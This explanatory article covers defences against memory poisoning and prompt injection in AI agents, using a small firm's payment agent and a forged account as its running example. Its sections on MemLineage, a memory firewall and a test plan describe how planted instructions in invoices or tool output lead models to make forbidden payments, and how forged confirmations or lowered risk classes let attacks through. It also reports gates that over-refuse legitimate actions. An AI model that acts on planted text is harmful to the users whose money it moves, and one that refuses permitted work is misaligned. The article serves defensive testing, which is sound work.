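In a test with 71 planted secrets, a simulated thief had every file and the current keys. The thief could recover none of the secrets with Linera, 70 after ordinary deletion, and 67 when each entry had its own key. For 60 of those 67, the exact secret was in a note that the model had written.

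The guarantee fails if an old master key survives, so the firm has to keep that key out of its ordinary backups. The guarantee also depends on recording everything in the model's context as a parent. When the researchers recorded only the three most similar items, the thief could still recover the topics of 13 secrets.

#### Whether a remaining hash is personal data

A hash can't be reversed, but anyone can hash a list of guesses and compare the results. There are at most ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a single graphics card can hash them all within a minute. In its *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques*, the Article 29 Working Party (2014), then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, classed hashing as pseudonymisation, which leaves the data personal.

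The firm can prevent guessing by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and deleting that number together with the text. But a plain hash of the source file, stored in a separate field, would still let someone confirm that the firm had received a particular document, so the file's hash needs the same treatment.

The law is less certain than the mathematics. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data isn't personal data for every holder in every case, and that it matters whether the holder can reasonably identify the person. A single hash in the accountant's mailbox therefore probably isn't personal data. The firm's own log is more likely to be, because the time, the writer and the links between entries may identify the courier even without the text. Linera also leaves its lineage graph readable. Ameur and colleagues argue that destroying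 the keys lets a firm show it has erased the data, but this is their reading of Article 17, not a regulator's.

### What the firm can't withdraw

If the agent has already paid F, changing its memory will not bring the money back. Hu and colleagues list actions taken before a revocation as an open problem. The lineage graph can still show which payments to investigate if the store records tool calls as descendants of the notes they used. MemTX records them this way, but for a reversible action it only logs that someone has to reverse it. Calling the bank should come before repairing the notes, because a recall is more likely to succeed while the money is still in the forger's account.

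The small firm also cannot withdraw copies that the agent sent to other firms, but it can send each recipient the id and hash of the withdrawn entry. The recipient can use this notice only if it stored the id and recorded which notes it derived from the entry. For personal data, Article 19 of the GDPR requires a firm to tell recipients about an erasure unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

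Notes that the firm has used to train a model still influence it after they are removed. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a model with an added set of trained weights. Withdrawing the notes stopped the agent from using them directly, but the model suppressed only 12.5% of the withdrawn material, compared with 8.7% before the withdrawal. A separate round of training raised the share suppressed to 86.4%. A firm that expects erasure requests can avoid the problem by keeping personal data out of training.

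## Testing whether stored labels change what the agent does

The small firm's store now has labels, approvals, signatures and a way to withdraw a source. None of these stops a payment to the forged account F unless a gate reads the label and refuses the call. The basic test is therefore to run the same task twice, changing only the note's label, and check whether the agent's action changes.

A provenance check can easily be installed and have no effect. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four memory defences on ordinary conversations, including a provenance check that blocks any message not from the user. The conversations had no origin field, and the software treated a missing origin as the user, so the check blocked none of 2,250 messages. Bhowmik noticed this and used the condition to measure random variation between runs, but in a table of each defence's drawbacks, the check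 would have appeared to have none.

Showing the label to the model is not enough either, because one of the models Zhan and colleagues tested ignored correct labels in a third of cases.

### How two gates use a label

MemLineage's gate, which Ouyang and Hou describe, checks a sensitive call in two steps. It finds the retrieved notes that the call's arguments mention and takes the least trusted label among them. It then applies a rule for each argument, which lists the kinds of source that may supply it. In a bank transfer, for example, a trusted bill or a new request from the user may supply the recipient. An outsider's to-do item may be in the model's context but cannot supply the recipient. There are five possible verdicts:

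| Verdict | What the gate does | Example at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Lets the call through | The account came from an allowed source |
| Deny | Refuses the call and tells the agent why | The account came from the invoice |
| Ask the user | Holds the call until the user decides | Ana sees F and where it came from |
| Remove and retry | Takes the untrusted notes out of the context and has the model propose the call again | The model tries again without the supplier note |
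| Replace and retry | Replaces only the disallowed argument with a value from an allowed source | The gate replaces F with the account in the accounting system |

Whoever deploys the agent chooses among the last four options. The replacement option lets the payment go through, but if the supplier really has changed banks, the money goes to the old account. The gate should therefore show Ana the change before the payment is made.

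MemLineage's gate finds the labels by searching the model's context for markers that the software placed around each note. Ouyang and Hou state that the model cannot reproduce these markers without escaping them. The gate would still be safer if it took only the entry's id from the context and looked up the label in the store, because several coding agents have confused imitation markers with real ones.

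The memory firewall of Xu and colleagues instead sets one minimum for each class of action. Before the agent runs, developers assign every tool to a class based on its declared side effects.

| Risk class | Least trusted source that may justify it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Read | External | Search, open a page |
| Navigate | User history | Open a saved workflow or an account page |
| Side effect | User-confirmed | Send an email, delete a file |
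| Purchase | User-confirmed | Pay, book, check out |
| Credential | User-confirmed | Change a password |

The firewall matches the call to the notes that support it, then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user to confirm that exact target. Under this table, Ana has to confirm even an account from the accounting system. A MemLineage rule could list the accounting system as an allowed source for the recipient, so she would not have to confirm it. But somebody has to write and maintain a rule for each argument of each tool.

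### MemLineage on scripted attacks

Ouyang and Hou first tested MemLineage with a scripted agent, which always follows a planted instruction unless the defence stops it. They used three kinds of attack:

| Defence | Entry from an unregistered writer | Entry planted through the agent's own writes | Outside content that the agent summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
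| Signatures and log | Stopped | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Signatures, log and lineage | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

Signatures stop the first attack because the planted entry has no valid signature from a known writer. In the other two attacks, the agent signs the entry itself, so the signature is valid and only the entry's link to an outside parent reveals the problem.

These results resemble those of a unit test. No language model takes part, so a thousand repetitions gave identical output, and the attack rate of 100% without a defence comes from the script. The results show that the gate refuses the call when the store has recorded the right parent, but not how often a real harness records the right parent or how often a real model would obey the planted text.

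Ouyang and Hou also scripted 13 sensitive actions, including bank transfers, emails, file operations and web requests, with both trusted evidence and an attacker's value in the context. A gate with one label for the whole context completed none of the actions. The gate with a rule for each argument blocked the attacker's value in all 13 and completed nine.

### MemLineage with live models

The first three attacks failed on a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex, even with no defence. The user's message in that test was only "any query", so the model had no reason to carry out the planted action. A zero success rate in such a test is therefore not evidence that a defence works.

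They then built a more realistic task. In the first session, the agent summarises an outside vendor's document into memory. In the second, it retrieves only the summary and proposes a tool call. The table shows how often it made the forbidden call, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Trials per set-up | No defence | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20 | 25% (11% to 47%) | 0% (0% to 16%) |
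| GPT-5.4 mini | 10 | 20% (6% to 51%) | 0% (0% to 28%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.3-Codex made five forbidden calls in 20 trials without the MemLineage defence and none in 20 with it. If the defence had no effect, all five calls would fall in the undefended group by chance about 2.4% of the time, so it probably helped. GPT-5.4 mini made two forbidden calls without the defence and none with it, a split that chance alone would produce about 24% of the time. GPT-5.2 never made the call, so its trials provide no evidence about whether the defence works.

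#### Refusing a call or correcting it

Ouyang and Hou also placed the gate in AgentDojo and ran six pairings of three banking tasks with two attacks. They ran the set once with the normal agent and once with an agent told to trust instructions in tool output.

| Gate setting | Normal agent: attacks | Normal agent: tasks done | Trusting agent: attacks | Trusting agent: tasks done | Trusting agent: calls blocked |
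|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, or signatures only | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| Deny | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 |
| Remove and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 31 |
| Replace and retry | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 |

Replacing the argument worked at least as well as the other settings and led to far fewer blocked calls than removing notes. With the notes removed, the model often proposed the same payment again, and the normal agent averaged 5.17 blocked calls per pair, compared with 0.33 when the gate replaced arguments.

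The differences in completed tasks are too small to rely on. The 95% interval is 44% to 97% for five of six tasks and 30% to 90% for four of six. The paper is also inconsistent about denying calls with the normal agent, giving four of six in its results section but two of six in its discussion.

The replacement values came from the benchmark's answer key, which stood in for sources such as a bank's invoice records. The firm would get this result only if it had a trusted record of each supplier's account. AgentDojo also has no memory between sessions, so these runs test the gate but not whether labels survive storage.

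The trusting agent sometimes correctly answered the user's question about spending and also paid the attacker. A test that measured only completed tasks would have counted those runs as successes.

### The memory firewall's results

Xu and colleagues tested the firewall on several sets of attacks and legitimate actions. Every legitimate action had a recorded confirmation from the user. Each cell after the second column gives the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of legitimate actions completed.

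| Test set | Attacks, legitimate actions | No defence | Content filter | Gate without reliable provenance | Full firewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 30, 12 | 93%, 100% | 20%, 50% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| Reworded to evade filters | 30, 12 | 93%, 100% | 93%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| AgentDojo tools | 96, 24 | 49%, 4% | 28%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| Local web server | 20, 5 | 100%, 100% | 30%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 100% |

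The content filter searches the notes for web addresses, payment terms and similar text. It stopped most of the synthetic attacks but no reworded attacks except those that also failed without it. On the web server, where an attack counted only if it changed something on the server, the filter blocked every legitimate action.

In the AgentDojo set, the undefended agent completed one of 24 legitimate actions, and the agent with the firewall completed all 24. A gate can only refuse calls, so it can't have caused this improvement, which probably came from the notes that the firewall also supplies. A test of a gate should therefore give the same notes to the agents with and without it.

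#### Separating the labels from the gate

Removing one part of the firewall at a time shows that it needs both reliable labels and a check. Careful source wording alone stopped almost nothing, and a check without reliable labels refused everything. A filter that looked for signs of origin in carelessly written notes did no better than no filter.

But a simpler filter, which screened the notes written with provenance before execution, also stopped every attack and refused no legitimate action in the four ablation settings. The ablation therefore doesn't show that the table of risk classes works better than this filter.

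Low attack rates can also hide a serious fault in the notes. When the small model Qwen2.5-3B wrote the notes, only 8% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without a defense, yet 99% of the notes presented outside content as the user's own history or as an approved workflow. A model that follows instructions more readily would probably act on more of these notes if it read the same store.

#### Masked and mislabelled metadata

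The most useful experiment for a builder is the one in which Xu and colleagues damaged the firewall's own metadata. The results differ sharply by kind of fault:

| Fault | Records affected | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Source missing | 10% | 0% | 89% |
| Source missing | 20% | 0% | 81% |
| Confirmation missing | 20% | 0% | 78% |
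| Source, confirmation and risk class each missing at random | 10% | 0% | 83% |
| Outside source labelled as user history | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Confirmation forged | 10% | 8.8% | 100% |
| Risk class lowered to read-only | 10% | 11.2% | 100% |

Users will complain when missing metadata causes refusals. Forged confirmations and lowered risk classes are more dangerous faults, but a firm that watches only for complaints would never notice them, because every legitimate action still goes through.

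The result for outside sources labelled as user history is reassuring only because every attack in this test needed a confirmation, which user history doesn't provide. The same mislabelling would let an outsider's note justify a navigation step, where user history is enough. A test therefore has to include actions at every level that the gate distinguishes.

### A test plan for the small firm

The firm can build its own test cases from its supplier records, with an invented account number in each so that the agent can only get the number from memory. Public benchmarks won't test this for the firm. Wang and colleagues surveyed work on provenance and found that neither of two memory benchmarks they examined tests whether a memory can be traced to its source or whether it caused a later action.

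| Test | Set-up | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Source pair | The user types the account in one conversation, and an emailed invoice gives it in the other | Pay in the first case only |
| Several rewrites | The agent rewrites the invoice's account in five successive notes before the request to pay | Refuse after every rewrite |
| Mixed sources | One note combines the user, the accounting system and the invoice | Use the name and terms, refuse the account |
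| Trusted tool | The accounting system returns a comment that a supplier typed | Refuse an account taken from the comment |
| Missing label | A script deletes the label from some notes | Read the notes, refuse payments based on them |
| Wrong label | A script raises some labels from 0 to 2 and forges some approvals | Detect edits to the store, and count the attacks that get through otherwise |
| Restored store | The administrator restores a copy from before Ana withdrew an approval | Refuse the payment |
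| Useful outside fact | The user asks the agent to send a courier the opening hours from a website | Send them without asking for approval |
| Genuine change of bank | A supplier emails its real new account | Ask Ana once, then pay |

Zhan and colleagues used the source pair design, and the other tests extend it. The trusted-tool test matters because a label can get lost at the tool even when every other part works. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), a defence based on trust levels stopped false claims from the web, but the attack succeeded every time the same claims came through a trusted tool. The success rate fell to zero once the tool's output inherited the label of its source.

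The last two tests are included because an untrusted memory may be accurate, as *Utility Under Attack* points out. The defence in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* blocked a false claim that a software project had moved to another database, but it gave the wrong answer when a correction from a low-trust source was right. A test plan without such cases would give a high score to a store that ignores everything from outside.

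To test wrong labels, the script must change only the copy that the gate reads. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) keeps a separate set of labels for scoring, which the corruption never touches. If the scorer also reads the damaged labels, it counts a payment to F as legitimate when the payment is based on a note whose label was changed to 2. A change made directly in the database should also fail the signature check. To test an error that happens before signing, the harness has to assign the wrong label itself. No later check can detect that error, so the test should measure how many attacks succeed for each wrong label.

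#### Making the comparison fair

Each case should run in four set-ups: with no labels, with labels the model can read but no gate, with the gate and the pipeline's own labels, and with the gate and labels a person has checked. If attacks succeed in the third set-up but fail in the fourth, the labels are wrong. If they succeed in both, the gate is failing.

The attacks have to work on the undefended agent, and new ones should be written for each defence. In *Same Facts, Different Decision* (2026), defences based on prompts blocked 41% to 57% of attacks recorded earlier against an undefended model, but they reduced the success of new attacks designed against each defence by only 24% to 38%. A gate that read provenance blocked all 75 recorded attacks and the new ones. *SAFE-Mem* (2026), which describes a memory design with labels on individual claims, also rewrites every attack to defeat one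 component at a time, for example by forging a signature from the account owner. The strongest rewrite raised attack success by 8 to 20 percentage points on undefended agents and by at most 1.4 points on agents with SAFE-Mem.

All the set-ups being compared must use the same model. Bhowmik reported that a defence lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, then found that 2.9 of those points came from running it on a different model. Even with the same model and the least random setting, adding the provenance check that never blocked anything changed the score on one conversation by 9 points. Bhowmik therefore ran each condition three times and compared the answers question by question.

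### What to report

- **Attack success rate:** with and without the defence.
- **Rightful completion:** also with and without the defence, and only for calls with the correct arguments.
- **False blocks:** the share of permitted tool calls that the gate refuses.
- **Approvals asked:** the number of prompts per completed task. In 200 of the firewall's tests on ordinary memory use and confirmed actions, users saw no extra prompts. In 50 further cases that lacked support, one confirmation was enough.
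- **Share of the store restricted:** the share of notes with an integrity of 0, counted separately for notes with no label at all.

Tests need to report false blocks and task completion together. In the firewall's AgentDojo set, the gate without reliable provenance had a false-block rate of only 4%, but the agent completed none of the 24 legitimate actions. The undefended agent had completed just one, and the gate blocked that action. *AGATE* (2026), a paper on a defence that tracks provenance at run time, reports that its gate refused calls in six of eleven harmless scenarios, but not how many tasks failed as a result. An agent can often recover from one refusal, so fewer than six may have failed.

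Refusals are also ambiguous in attack tests. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) does not report attack success rates for its gates because a refused call may mean either that the gate stopped the attack or that the agent gave up the whole task. Checking whether the agent completed the user's original task in the same run distinguishes the two. The paper also found that pattern-matching filters flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions, while gates that read delivery metadata flagged none.

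It also helps to count how often the planted content is stored, how often it is retrieved, and how often the attack succeeds. With one model, SAFE-Mem stored the planted content in 38% of attack cases but retrieved it for the attacker's request in only 1.1%, compared with 30.2% for the undefended agent. The attack still succeeded in 2.6% of cases, more often than the planted content was retrieved, so some successes probably had another cause. The plan should therefore include runs with no planted content.

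*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) found that a tool call can be correct by the usual standard and still depend heavily on untrusted context. The harness should therefore log which entries supplied each argument, even when the payment goes to the right account.

A store that retrieves less will look safer. In Ouyang and Hou's scripted tests, a set-up that withheld all memories stopped every attack but failed all four harmless tasks. Wang, Wang and colleagues compare methods only when each has retrieved the same share of the evidence the task needs.

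#### How many trials

When no attack succeeds in n trials, the upper end of the 95% interval for the success rate is roughly 3.84 / (n + 3.84), using Ouyang and Hou's method. The last column gives the chance of seeing no successes if the true success rate is 2%.

| Trials without a success | Upper end of the interval | Chance of missing a 2% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 82% |
| 20 | 16% | 67% |
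| 50 | 7% | 36% |
| 100 | 4% | 13% |
| 400 | 1% | Under 0.1% |

The formula assumes independent trials, so the row for 50 applies to Zhan and colleagues' pairs, which came from 50 conversations. For the firewall, Xu and colleagues report an upper limit of 0.5%, based on no successes in 629 attacks. But Ouyang and Hou counted only 35 attack tasks in AgentDojo. If variations on the same task tend to succeed or fail together, the limit could be as high as 10%. The firm would learn more from testing 50 different suppliers and wordings than from running ten cases 40 times each.

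### How common faults show up

| Fault | What the figures look like |
|---|---|
| The gate never reads the label | Attack success and rightful completion are nearly equal in the source pairs, and the gate refuses nothing |
| One label covers a whole session | Attack success and completion are both near zero, and most of the store is restricted |
| Merge code drops the label, and missing means untrusted | No attacks succeed, but completion falls and the share of notes without a label rises |
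| Merge code drops the label, and missing means normal | The source pairs pass, but attacks succeed after a merge |
| The code takes the maximum instead of the minimum | Tests with one source pass, and mixed notes let the attacker's account through |
| A tool's output gets the tool's own label | Only the trusted-tool test fails |
| The store forgets distant parents | Attacks fail after one or two rewrites and succeed after more |
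| The gate accepts an old copy of the store | Only the restore test fails |
| The approval screen asks too often | Completion stays high, and approvals per task rise |
| The attack is too weak | Attack success is near zero in every set-up, including the one without labels |

Several of these faults don't affect the results of the simple source pairs, so a firm that runs only those pairs would approve a broken store. The pairs and the rewriting test need few enough resources to run after every change to the consolidation prompt, the merge code or the model. The restore test needs a copy of the whole system, so the firm can run it less often, such as when it changes how it makes backups.
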